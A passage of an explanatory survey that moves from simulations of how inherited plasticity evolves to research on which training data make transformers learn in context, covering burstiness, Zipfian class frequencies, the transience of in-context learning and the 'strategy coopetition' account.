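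In Le's simulations without copying, however, the population lost the target before change was frequent enough to favor plasticity. The simulated genes don't mutate, so the population couldn't recover. Copying successful members of the previous generation made learning faster and lowered the rate of change needed to favor plasticity, but in a constant environment no amount of copying made selection favor it. Le concludes that plasticity is useful because the environment changes, and that social learning reduces its disadvantages enough for it to evolve.

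Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, found that frequent change can preserve plasticity even when an animal meets only one environment in its life. A lifelong fixed trait is then the best possible for that animal, provided it is the right one, since plasticity has a cost. They simulated animals that inherit two numbers, a and b, and develop a trait

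P = a + bC

where C is a cue from the environment. The slope b measures plasticity, and fitness falls with the size of b whether or not the animal uses it. Like the water flea's armor, this is an inherited response to a cue, not learning. The environment had ten states, and the right trait in each was 6 − 2C, so a slope of −2 and an a of 6 fitted every state exactly.

Plasticity lowers the perfect rule's performance by 0.2 on the model's scale. A fixed trait set at the average target loses about 1.6 because it doesn't match the current state, though a fixed trait that matches exactly loses nothing. Populations of 1,000 evolved the perfect rule when the state changed every generation. When it changed every 4,000 generations on average, they evolved almost no plasticity (a slope of about zero) and readapted after each change. According to a separate calculation, plasticity would have been better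 in the long run in both cases.

This happened because evolution had two phases after each change. Suppose a population has a = 4 and slope b = 0, and the state switches to one with a cue of 3, where the right trait is 0. A mutation that lowers b by 0.01 brings the trait 0.03 closer to the target and adds a penalty of only 0.001, so selection favors it. Once the trait fits, selection keeps it there but shrinks the slope towards zero, since a fixed trait fits equally well without the penalty. Frequent changes interrupt this second phase, and the slope left over from one state becomes the starting point for the next. So selection opposes plasticity only after the population has caught up with its environment, and not all the time, as the paper's title suggests.

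If this is right, anything that slows evolution should have the same effect as changing the state more often. Rago and colleagues kept the state changing every 4,000 generations but made mutations 100 times smaller, and the perfect rule evolved, although it took much longer. They also ruled out the usual explanation, that plastic lineages outcompete non-plastic ones over many environments. The results were nearly the same in a version where such competition was impossible, because the whole population shared one genotype and each mutation either replaced it or disappeared at once.

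The model's cue is always accurate, which favors plasticity. The model also assumes a kind of plasticity cost that few studies of real organisms have found, which works against plasticity. Rago and colleagues argue that unreliable cues would create a similar conflict between short-term and long-term success. Without such a conflict, they say, slow evolution affects only how soon plasticity evolves, not whether it does.

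Their result means that whether an inherited response will be flexible depends on how often the environment changes and also on the amount of genetic change that accumulates between environmental changes. Rago and colleagues call this amount the learning rate, after the step size in machine learning. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by García-Galindo and Ahnert with a similar result. Plasticity emerged in alternating environments, and four factors controlled it, including the time between switches and the mutation rate.

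## What kind of training data makes a transformer learn from its context?

Large language models developed in-context learning although nobody designed their training to produce it. This was puzzling because words mostly keep their meanings from one document to the next, so a network could store those meanings in its weights. Chan and colleagues studied the puzzle in a controlled experiment, and many later studies of which data produce in-context learning build on it.

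The researchers suspected that certain properties of natural text lead transformers to learn from their context. Words come in clusters, so a surname that appears once in an article will probably appear again a few lines later. A few words are very common and many are rare. A word can have several meanings, and several words can share a meaning. To test these properties separately, the researchers built them into sequences of images.

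### Eight labeled characters and a query

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The researchers trained on about 1,600 of these characters, or classes, and kept the rest for testing. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query. The loss depended only on the network's prediction of the query's label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, unlike in earlier designs that deliberately produced in-context learning.

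In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight labeled images. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't succeed by copying the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, all the characters were random, so there was only about a 0.5% chance that the query's character was among the eight. A dataset's burstiness was its share of bursty sequences.

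Because labels never change, a network gets the same answer to a bursty sequence from its weights as from its context. Chan and colleagues therefore describe its reliance on one or the other as a bias rather than a mistake.

The researchers used a separate test for each method. In the test of in-context learning, the context held four drawings of each of two new characters, with one character randomly assigned the label 0 and the other the label 1. The researchers compared only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so random guessing would be right half the time. Training had already used these labels for other characters, which if anything made the test harder, because the network had to override the old associations.

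In the test of in-weights learning, the query was a familiar character that did not appear in the context. A random guess among the possible labels would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

### Repetition inside the context

Networks learned better in context, and worse in their weights, when more of the training sequences were bursty. They did almost as well with characters they had never seen as with familiar characters whose labels the researchers had reassigned, so they were not simply retrieving examples from training. Some networks lost part of their ability to learn in context as training went on.

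Repetition helps because a transformer needs two attention steps to use labeled examples. One attaches each label to the image before it, and the other finds the earlier image that matches the query, so that the network can copy its label. Researchers call this pair of steps an induction head. Neither step lowers the loss much without the other, so training only weakly favors either one alone.

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, tried to make the matching step easier. They followed the 2022 design, with 90% bursty sequences, but in some runs they replaced the other drawings of the query's character with exact copies of the query image. In-context learning became stronger and lasted longer. A single exact copy was enough, so they conclude that burstiness is not essential. That conclusion depends on how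 burstiness is defined, since an item that recurs even once in a short context is still clustered. Their result does show that the context doesn't need several examples of the query's class.

It also shows that burstiness worked in 2022 partly because of the images used. On three harder collections, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and the texture collection DTD, bursty sequences alone produced no in-context learning. Adding exact copies produced it on all three and left in-weights learning largely unaffected. Handwritten characters are simple enough for a network to learn to match different drawings of the same character, while two photographs of the same kind of object may have little in common. Text has an advantage because a repeated word is usually the same token each time.

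Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured how much repetition speeds up training. Their networks received a list of paired tokens, such as A–X and B–Y, followed by the first token of one pair, and had to produce its partner. They were tested on lists without repetition. In-context learning appeared up to four times sooner if the queried token had occurred several times within a training list, and up to twice as soon if certain tokens were common across the dataset. But too much repetition led to a shortcut. When the queried token occurs two or more times, a network can do well by choosing the most frequent partner in the list, which fails on lists without repetition. The second repeated character in the 2022 design prevents a similar shortcut.

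The same experiments revealed an effect that Chan and colleagues could not have seen, because their contexts always held eight pairs. Without repetition, the number of training steps before the ability appeared followed

steps ≈ 0.55 · V^0.79 · N^2.25

where V is the number of different tokens and N the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the wait by about 4.8, while doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by about 1.7. The exponents vary with the task, the network and the training algorithm, but theory also points to a steep rise. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. A longer context gives a trained network more to learn from, but it makes the ability slower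 to develop.

Repetition also has a disadvantage once a network can learn in context, because similar examples tell it less than varied ones. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied networks that infer a linear rule from noisy examples. When the examples in a context are correlated with one another but not with the query, the network does only as well as it would with a shorter context of independent examples. The length of that shorter context is

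ℓ_eff = ℓ(1 + ρ)/(k + ρ)

where ℓ is the actual number of examples, ρ is the variance of the noise, and k measures the correlation and equals 1 when the examples are independent. If ρ = 0.25 and k = 2, then 100 examples are worth about 56. Correlation between the query and the context had the opposite effect and lowered the error, most of all in networks with the standard kind of attention. The 2022 bursty sequences combined both kinds of repetition, since the query resembled three of the examples and those three resembled one another. The formula holds only for fairly weak correlations, and it describes how well a trained network performs, not whether in-context learning appears.

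### Many classes and many tasks

Burstiness alone was not enough. Chan and colleagues kept the share of bursty sequences at 90% and increased the number of training classes from 100 to 1,600, which improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. This might be partly because the network sees each character less often when there are more of them. But even after the same number of exposures to each character, the networks trained on 1,600 classes memorized much more slowly.

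They then rotated and mirrored the images to make 12,800 classes, and in-context learning improved again. This result is harder to interpret because some characters are symmetrical. A mirrored letter O looks the same as the original but has a different label, so some characters in the larger set had more than one label, which can also favor in-context learning.

These results fit the explanation that anything that makes answers harder to store in the weights makes training favor in-context learning. In support of this, Bratulić and colleagues made memorizing harder, for example by adding classes or swapping some of the labels, and concluded that networks are then more likely to learn in context. A larger vocabulary delayed in-context learning in Zucchet and colleagues' task, which seems to conflict with this explanation. But only the context holds the answer in that task, so a larger vocabulary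 can't favor in-context learning by making memorizing harder. It only makes the matching harder to learn. When a network can use either method, the added difficulty of memorizing probably matters more.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a sharper boundary by varying the number of tasks instead of the number of characters. Each of their training sequences contained 16 examples of an input x, a list of eight numbers, and an output

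y = w·x + noise

The eight numbers in w define the task and stay the same throughout a sequence. The network has to infer them from the examples to predict the next output. Before training, the researchers drew M random tasks, and every training sequence used one of them.

The best possible solution for these M tasks is to store them all and compare the examples with each. It estimates w as a weighted average of the stored tasks, ŵ = Σᵢ cᵢwᵢ, where the weight of each task depends on how well it fits the examples:

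cᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The best solution for all possible tasks, including new ones, is ridge regression, which calculates w from the examples without a list of stored tasks:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the inputs from the context, y holds the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, which reduces the effect of noise when there are few examples.

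Suppose w is a single number, σ² is 0.25, and training used only two tasks, w = 1 and w = −1. The context contains 16 examples of a new task, all with x = 1 and y = 0.5. The memorizing solution gives w ≈ 1, because its only candidates are 1 and −1, and 1 fits the examples better. Ridge regression gives 8/16.25 ≈ 0.49. More examples like these would not help the memorizing solution, even though w = 0.5 fits them exactly.

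Both solutions use the context, but the memorizing one uses it only to choose among stored answers, much as a water flea uses a chemical in the water to choose between inherited body shapes.

With up to 64 tasks, the trained transformers behaved like the memorizing solution, so they did very well on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, they behaved more like ridge regression, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, training on more sequences from the same tasks brought the networks closer to the memorizing solution and made them worse on new tasks. Above it, the additional sequences brought them closer to ridge regression.

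The behavior above the threshold is surprising because storing all the tasks would still have given a lower training loss. With 32,768 tasks, a network in the standard runs trained on each one about 3,900 times and still learned the general method. The threshold was lower in a smaller transformer, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, probably because a smaller network can store fewer. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold further, though it also made the predictions worse. Doubling the length of w roughly doubled the threshold, although the space of possible tasks grows much faster than that.

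Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found similar boundaries with a different kind of data. They trained transformers on a finite set of Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Whether a network memorized the chains or generalized beyond them depended on how many there were.

These experiments refine the 2022 finding about numbers of classes by showing that the variety of the data matters separately from its quantity. Adding data without variety can make in-context learning worse.

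### Labels that vary and contexts that mislead

To imitate words with several senses, Chan and colleagues gave each character several possible labels and chose one at random for each sequence. The character kept that label throughout the sequence, as a word usually keeps one sense within a text. In-context learning increased with the number of labels per character, which they call label multiplicity. A network that had only memorized a character's four equally likely labels would guess the current one correctly a quarter of the time, while a network that used context could get it from the three labeled examples in a bursty sequence.

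They also changed the within-class variation, or how much examples of the same class differ. In the easiest version, each class was a single image. Intermediate versions added random noise to the pixels, and the hardest used all 20 people's drawings. To their surprise, more variation led to more in-context learning. Variation makes it harder to match a query to examples in the context, but it evidently hindered memorizing more.

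This can be reconciled with the finding that exact copies help, because the two results involve variation in different places. When each class is a single image, the copies in the context are exact, but the class is also easy to memorize. Bratulić and colleagues put exact copies in the context while the class as a whole still varied, so matching was easy and memorizing stayed hard. Their result therefore limits the 2022 finding. Variation between training sequences favors in-context learning, but variation between the query and its match can prevent it.

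*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) treats the importance of rare tokens, burstiness and within-class variation as established, and notes that without them in-context learning appears much later or not at all. Much of this work still compares the 2022 training data with data that force a network to use its context. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses bursty sequences with permanent labels and sequences whose labels change at random every time.

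Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, explored the range between these extremes using two variables from the biological theory of plasticity. Each Omniglot character had a label of 0 or 1, which stayed the same at each training step with probability γ and otherwise switched. The first variable, stability, was α = 2γ − 1. Each context held two labeled images, one showing the same character as the query. The second variable, ρ, was the probability that each label in the context was correct.

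After 50,000 steps they gave the networks contexts whose labels had nothing to do with the current training labels. They then calculated

S = E_w / (E_c + E_w)

where E_c is the network's error if the context is right and E_w its error if the training labels are right. S is near 1 for a network that follows the context and near 0 for one that follows its weights.

As long as stability was below 0.95, S depended mainly on how reliable the context was. It fell steeply only when labels were close to permanent. This may be because even labels that look stable from one step to the next change too fast for the weights to store them. At α = 0.95, a label lasts 40 steps on average. Each step used 128 sequences, so if queries were spread evenly over the 1,623 characters, each character was the query only about three times before its label switched.

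When the context was always right, the networks kept following it even if the labels never changed. The bursty sequences of 2022 also had permanent labels and a context that was always correct, so in-context learning can prevail even when it is no more accurate than relying on the weights. Ku and colleagues found broadly similar effects when networks had to predict points on a sine curve from ten noisy examples. The networks relied more on their weights when the curves were stable and more on the context when the examples were less noisy.

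### Common and rare items

In all the experiments of 2022 described so far, networks that were good at one kind of learning were poor at the other. Large language models are good at both, and Chan and colleagues suspected that the uneven frequency of words was the reason. So far every class had been equally common. They now used a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of a class depends on its rank x:

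p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

Classes are ranked from most common (rank 1) to least common. The exponent α (different from the α that measures stability) sets the skew, and at α = 0 all classes are equally common. The table gives results for 12,800 classes and 90% bursty sequences. The share of the ten most common classes is calculated from the formula.

| Zipf exponent | Share of the ten most common classes | In-context learning | In-weights learning of common classes | In-weights learning of rare classes |
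|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | Strong | None | None |
| 1 | 29% | Strong | Strong | None |
| 3 | 99.6% | Lost | Weaker than its peak | None |

At an exponent of 1, the networks memorized common classes and used the context for the others. They did not memorize rare classes at any exponent. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and note that the best exponent may differ under other training conditions.

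The two abilities also coexisted less smoothly than the table suggests. The test of in-context learning compared only the outputs for labels 0 and 1. When the researchers counted all possible outputs, networks trained at an exponent of 1 answered with a label from the context less often, so they did noticeably worse, though still better than chance. These networks could process a sequence in both ways but didn't reliably use the right one. The test was especially hard for them because 0 and 1 were the labels of the two most common classes in their training data.

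In later work, Zucchet and colleagues found that in-context learning appeared sooner when they made two tokens more common than the rest. They regard this advantage of uneven data as temporary, since more varied data are better if training is long enough.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) studies a related kind of skew. The training data come from many tasks, each defined by numerical parameters, and the experiments vary how often extreme parameter values occur. Extreme values are uncommon in a heavy-tailed distribution, but much less so than on a bell curve. On a standard bell curve, a value of 6 is about 66 million times less likely than a value of 0. In Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, it is only 169 times less likely. A learner that assumes a bell curve therefore needs far more evidence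 to infer that a task is extreme.

They show mathematically that heavy tails help a network identify the right task from its context, especially when test tasks differ from training tasks. But heavy tails also weaken the guarantee that a network will do as well on new tasks as on its training data, which matters most when data are scarce. Their experiments with random processes supported both predictions. They argue that this trade-off explains why skew in the earlier experiments helped only up to a point. The connection is plausible but loose, because the tails in their analysis describe how extreme the tasks are, whereas a Zipf exponent describes how often classes occur.

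### Recurrent networks on the same data

To test whether the data alone were responsible, Chan and colleagues also replaced the transformer with a simple recurrent network and with an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the network remembers. Both had the same number of layers as the transformer and roughly the same number of weights. For example, a 12-layer LSTM had about 628,000 weights, and the transformer had about 831,000. They trained each type of network 15 times at each of two depths, with different learning rates.

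The recurrent networks never did better than chance at in-context learning. They were also no better than transformers at memorizing, so they didn't fail just because they had a stronger bias towards storing information in their weights. Transformers also failed when trained on the wrong data, so both the data and the architecture mattered.

Recurrent networks can learn in context, even though those in the 2022 experiment didn't. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023), gated recurrent networks learned to infer a linear rule from examples in their input, and their solution matched that of a simple form of attention. The recurrent networks that Lange and Sprekeler trained on slot-machine problems also learned within each simulated life. Both tasks rewarded a network for using its recent inputs, whereas in the 2022 experiment the weights could supply every answer. The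 safer conclusion is that recurrent networks of the size tested in 2022 didn't develop in-context learning as a by-product of training on data with permanent labels.

### Contrast among the examples

The experiments so far mostly used small networks and artificial tasks. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open language models with one to eight billion weights, meaning that they trained the finished models further on a narrower task, such as translating from English or turning questions into database queries. During this training they put worked examples in the context and varied how closely the examples resembled the sentence or question the model had to handle.

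Models trained with random examples gradually lost the ability to use a helpful one. Given a close match at test time, they did worse than models trained without any examples. Always choosing the most similar examples available preserved the use of context but weakened in-weights learning. In most tasks, these models did poorly when no close match was available, and they were more likely to copy from the context whether or not the example was relevant. Database queries were an exception, because the pool of examples was so small that even the most similar ones were often not very similar.

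Mixing three kinds of context worked best over the whole range: random examples, only similar examples, and one similar example among random ones. The researchers also added paraphrases of the target to some contexts, because a small pool may not contain a close match. With this mixture, the models kept both kinds of learning without copying blindly more often.

Malu and colleagues argue that burstiness alone doesn't account for the value of contrast within a context. If a model sees only relevant examples, training doesn't reward it for learning which ones are relevant. The 2022 experiments already included this kind of contrast, although nobody varied it. Each bursty sequence held three images of the query's character and five of other characters, and some sequences contained no match. The experiments therefore measured the effect of burstiness in data that also taught the network to tell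 a match from a distraction. Malu and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already learn in context, so their results are better evidence about what preserves the ability than about what first produces it.

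## Does in-context learning last when training runs long?

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, when networks trained only on bursty sequences showed no sign of losing in-context learning. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same kind of data for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked some time after step 500,000 and then faded.

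### Fifty million steps

Every training sequence in the 2023 experiments was bursty, so a network could get each answer from either the context or its weights. Some networks had already lost in-context learning in the 2022 experiments, but their training data included sequences without the query's character, which a network can solve only from its weights. In-context learning faded in the 2023 experiments even without such sequences.

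The standard 12-layer network reached 100% accuracy on the training sequences. Its accuracy on sequences with reassigned labels rose and then fell, while its accuracy on the test of in-weights learning rose slowly. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the drop in accuracy on reassigned labels.

The loss can keep falling after every answer is correct, because it shrinks as the network becomes more certain. Singh and colleagues suspect that this explains the decline of in-context learning, though they left the idea for later work to test. Attention always puts some weight on the wrong items, so a match with the context is never perfect, and a network that has memorized the label can be more certain than one that relies on the context.

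In a full run, a network saw 1.6 billion sequences, and each character was the query about a million times, so the network had many chances to memorize the labels. It can't have memorized whole sequences, because the characters and drawings allow more than 10²⁷ different sequences.

### What delays the loss

The researchers varied the network and the data to see whether the decline would go away. The table compares each change with the rest of its series.

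| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as steep |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| More characters (1,600 to 12,800) | Higher | Gentler |
| Longer lists of numbers at each position | Higher | Gentler |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | Much later | Gentler |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | Never appears | None |
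| Language-model embeddings instead of images | Lower and earlier | Faster |

None of these changes made in-context learning permanent. Adding layers didn't even delay its loss, and in-context learning peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in a 12-layer one.

Adding characters helped in-context learning more than adding drawings of each character. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 labeled drawings, one with 20 drawings of each of 12,800 characters and the other with 160 drawings of each of 1,600 characters. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with more characters, perhaps because each character appears less often and is harder to memorize. It did worse with 160 drawings per character than with 20. This limits the 2022 finding that within-class variation favors in-context learning, since too much variation weakens it.

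Skewed data delayed the loss of in-context learning up to a point. At a Zipf exponent of 1, a network whose training stopped early could have both in-context and in-weights learning, as in the 2022 experiments. At an exponent of 2, the ten most common characters make up about 94% of the data, and a network can do well by memorizing them.

For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the images with token embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. The embeddings came from LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and the researchers grouped similar ones into 3,200 classes of five. One class contained the tokens for Britain, England, Madrid, Spanish and *Espagne*. In-context learning appeared from only some sets of random starting weights, but whenever it appeared, it later declined. The loss therefore also occurs with inputs other than handwritten characters,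 although the task was still to label items rather than read text.

### Limited room and smaller weights

Singh and colleagues proposed that the two kinds of learning compete for room in the network. All the layers of a transformer read from and add to the same list of numbers at each position, and a longer list can hold more information. In the table, in-context learning lasted longer in networks with longer lists.

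To test whether longer lists simply make a network better at in-context learning, the researchers trained other networks on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Longer lists consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning. This suggests that longer lists help in-context learning mainly by reducing its competition with in-weights learning.

The most effective remedy in the 2023 study was L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

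L + λ·Σθ²

Here L is the usual loss, the sum runs over the weights θ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ increased, in-context learning declined more slowly and then stopped declining within the length of training. In-weights learning faded instead, which suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights. A likely reason is that one matching rule works for every character, while memorizing 1,600 labels requires extra weights. When λ was above 0.0001, the penalty was too strong, so in-context learning faded again and in-weights learning never developed.

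A penalty on the attention weights alone didn't prevent the decline, but a penalty on the image encoder, or on the layers that transform each position separately, reduced it. Earlier research had found that transformers store facts mostly in those position-wise layers, so this result also supports the idea of competition.

Regularization has a serious drawback, because the networks that kept in-context learning had little or no in-weights learning. Singh and colleagues knew of no better way to keep both than to stop training at the right time.

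### Forgetting on purpose

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tried to keep both kinds of learning by repeatedly erasing part of what a network had memorized. They focused on what they call structural in-context learning, in which a network can use the context even for a token whose embedding is random numbers, so the weights hold no information about it. Ordinary in-context learning, which they call conditional, requires only that the network use the context for tokens it knows.

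Their main task was a tiny artificial grammar. A network might be given "dog is happy" or "is happy dog", followed by the query "dog", and have to output "happy dog dog". To do this, it must identify which word is the noun. It can memorize that "dog" is a noun, or infer this from word order, because the word right after "is" is always an adjective. One word in ten could be either a noun or an adjective, so memorizing alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. Without such ambiguous words, no in-context solution emerged.

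Networks could handle words with random embeddings early in training, but they soon lost this ability. Most kept using the context for familiar words. When word frequencies were very skewed, with a Zipf exponent of 1.5, networks eventually lost in-context learning altogether and failed on rare words. L2 regularization didn't help with rare or random words, though it had preserved conditional in-context learning in 2023 experiments.

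The first remedy, active forgetting, comes from earlier work on adding new languages to existing models. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers replaced all the embeddings with new random numbers but did not reset the other weights. Each reset erased what the embeddings had stored about individual words, but the rule about the word after "is" remained useful. Resetting a word's embedding also made it look much like a word the network had never seen. Networks trained this way handled random embeddings almost perfectly, but they could no longer memorize individual words.

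Anand and colleagues therefore developed temporary forgetting, which uses the same resets for the first N steps and then lets the embeddings train normally. The network first learns the rule, then memorizes common words while still using the context for rare ones. A larger N makes the network rely more on the context. If N is too small, the resets preserve structural learning only some of the time. The method produced both kinds of learning at every Zipf exponent of 1 or more that they tested.

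Probabilistic temporary forgetting is a variant for models that have already finished training. In each step of further training, it replaces the embeddings of about 10% of the tokens with random ones, then restores the originals after the weights have changed.

They also tested these methods on a version of the 2022 labeling task, with token embeddings instead of images. Structural learning disappeared under normal training, but temporary forgetting preserved it. Conditional learning lasted even without forgetting, so the experiment doesn't show whether resets would stop the slow decline that Singh and colleagues saw over millions of steps.

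### The strategy that takes over

The 2023 study described the decline as a switch from in-context to in-weights learning, but one of its extra tests suggested something more complicated. Networks did better at naming a familiar character if its correct label appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong character. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues investigated this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), using a transformer small enough to analyze piece by piece. It had two attention-only layers. Each sequence contained two labeled characters, from a set of 12,800, and a query that always showed one of those two.

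Suppose the character X always has the label 24 in training, and Y always has the label 25. The researchers used four tests, each with X as the query.

| Context | What a correct or revealing answer shows |
|---|---|
| X and Y with the new labels 0 and 1 | In-context learning |
| Two other characters with their usual labels | In-weights learning without help from the context |
| Two other characters, one of them wrongly labeled 24 | That the network knows X's label, at least when it can see it |
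| X labeled 25 and Y labeled 24 | 25 shows in-context learning, and 24 shows reliance on the weights |

By the end of training, the network scored 98.7% on the third test, which compared only the two labels in the context, so chance was 50%. On the second test, where the right label was not in the context, the network chose it from all 12,800 labels only 0.08% of the time (chance is about 0.008%), even after 16 times as much training as in the main run.

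Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning, or CIWL. The weights store which label belongs to which character, and the context limits the choice to the labels it contains. It works somewhat like the swamp sparrow's inherited filter. The strategy also fits the training data, because every training context contained the correct label.

In-context learning and CIWL coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. On the fourth test, the network at first mostly followed the context, then did so about half the time, and finally always gave the label from its weights. In-context learning therefore gave way to a strategy that still uses the context, but only as a list of candidates.

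### Two strategies with one part in common

The two strategies differ in the first layer and use almost the same second layer. For in-context learning, each label in the first layer attends to the character before it, and the two layers together form an induction head. For CIWL, each label attends to itself, and in the second layer the query finds and copies the label that the weights associate with its character.

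To check this, the researchers saved copies of the network throughout training and replaced the second layer of each earlier copy with the final version of that layer. The copies behaved almost as before, except those from the very start of training. The researchers then froze the first layer at a chosen moment and kept training the rest of the network. The network's behavior stayed much as it had been at that moment. The change from in-context learning to CIWL therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

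It is less certain how the same second layer can serve both strategies. Singh and colleagues believe that in CIWL the first layer turns each label into something like a typical picture of its character, which the second layer can match with the query, but they found this hard to verify directly.

### Why in-context learning appears at all

If CIWL eventually replaces in-context learning, it is puzzling that in-context learning develops first. Surprisingly, the network made very slow progress when the researchers gave the characters new random labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could solve the task. Progress was slow because neither half of an induction head helps much alone.

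They then repeated the experiment, this time copying in the second layer from a finished run on ordinary bursty data, along with the weights that turn its result into an answer. They kept these parts fixed and trained the rest, and in-context learning developed quickly. But the finished run had gone through a period of in-context learning, so its second layer could have been a leftover from that period.

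A stricter version of the experiment removed this possibility. The researchers trained a network on data that CIWL could solve and in-context learning couldn't, and copied its second layer at various points in training. Second layers copied after about 10 million to 32 million sequences let another network learn in context. Earlier ones presumably weren't developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialized. So a network that is learning CIWL also builds something that in-context learning needs.

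CIWL can also prevent in-context learning. A network that had already mastered CIWL never developed in-context learning when it was trained further on bursty data. When training continued from an earlier stage, in-context learning appeared and then faded. In-context learning therefore develops only because CIWL develops slowly, since the network must store a label for each of 12,800 characters. With 1,600 characters and five drawings of each, in-context learning didn't appear, probably because CIWL developed too quickly. This may explain why in-context learning needed many classes in the 2022 experiments.

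Singh and colleagues call the relationship "strategy coopetition", a term from game theory for competitors that also cooperate. They also tested two other explanations:

- In-context learning might be a necessary step towards CIWL. But when the researchers prevented the first layer from looking at the previous item, which blocks in-context learning, CIWL developed almost as usual.
- The random starting weights might happen to be close to an in-context solution. The researchers identified the three parts of the first layer that in-context learning relied on, disabled them and trained again from the same starting weights. In-context learning was slightly late but still developed.

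The order can also be reversed. In the two-layer transformers of *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, in-weights learning came first. It solved the easy queries, about common tokens that never varied, and so left less error for in-context learning to correct. The gradient that favors in-context learning shrank to about this fraction of its former size:

f_r + (1 − f_r)·f_v

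Here f_r is the share of queries about rare tokens, and f_v is the share with within-class variation. If 10% of queries are about rare tokens and 20% have within-class variation, the fraction is 0.28, so training favors in-context learning about a quarter as strongly as it otherwise would.

### A small model of the race

To show that cooperation and competition are enough to produce the rise and fall, Singh and colleagues reduced the network to four lists of numbers. The list *a* stands for what the first layer does in in-context learning, and *d* for what it does in CIWL. The lists *b* and *c* stand for the second layer, which both strategies use. Starred lists are the correct values, and gradient descent changes the others to reduce this loss:

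L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ means that every number in one list multiplies every number in the others, so a strategy works only if all three of its lists are right. The first bracket is the error of in-context learning plus a constant μ, and the next factor is the error of CIWL. Because these two factors are multiplied, the network can lower the loss by improving either one. The last term, with strength α, penalizes the network for using *a* and *d* at the same time.

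The researchers set both μ and α to 0.1. They gave *a*, *b* and *c* 20 numbers each and *d* 160, which makes *d* slower to learn. The simulation then goes as follows:

1. The lists *a*, *b* and *c* become nearly correct, so in-context learning develops. The first bracket falls to about 0.1 but can't go lower because of μ.
2. The remaining loss is about 0.1 times the error of CIWL, so gradient descent still gains by improving *d*. The lists *b* and *c* are already in place.
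3. As *d* grows, the last term penalizes the combination of *a* and *d*. Once CIWL is correct, its error is zero, and it no longer matters whether *a* is right. The penalty pushes *a* to zero, and in-context learning disappears.

If μ is zero, in-context learning alone can bring the loss to zero. Training then puts no pressure on the network to develop *d*, so in-context learning lasts.

The model also unexpectedly showed CIWL getting slightly worse just as in-context learning neared completion. When its designers looked again at the real transformer, they found a similar dip. But the model can't explain where CIWL's advantage comes from, because the designers built in that advantage by setting μ above zero. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) attributes the same rise and fall to underfitting, since a network can pass through a rough version of the memorizing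 solution that happens to generalize.

### Data that make it last

Singh and colleagues guessed that CIWL has the advantage because its matching task is easier. In-context learning has to match the query with another person's drawing of the same character, which may look quite different, while CIWL matches the query with a label, and labels never vary. If the drawing in the context were identical to the query, in-context learning should no longer be at a disadvantage, and μ would in effect be zero.

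They trained networks on data in which each character still had 20 drawings, so memorizing was as hard as before, but the context now held an exact copy of the query. In-context learning developed and stayed. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network like those in the 2023 study, but that evidence is weaker because in-context learning hadn't completely faded in the comparison run without copies either. Bratulić and colleagues likewise found that exact copies make in-context learning last longer.

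Other small changes had less predictable effects. In two-layer transformers that also had the usual feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, in-context learning rose and fell similarly in the main setting. With only five drawings of each character, however, it faded and then returned. Singh and colleagues therefore avoid claims about how such networks would behave with further training.

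### Networks that keep both

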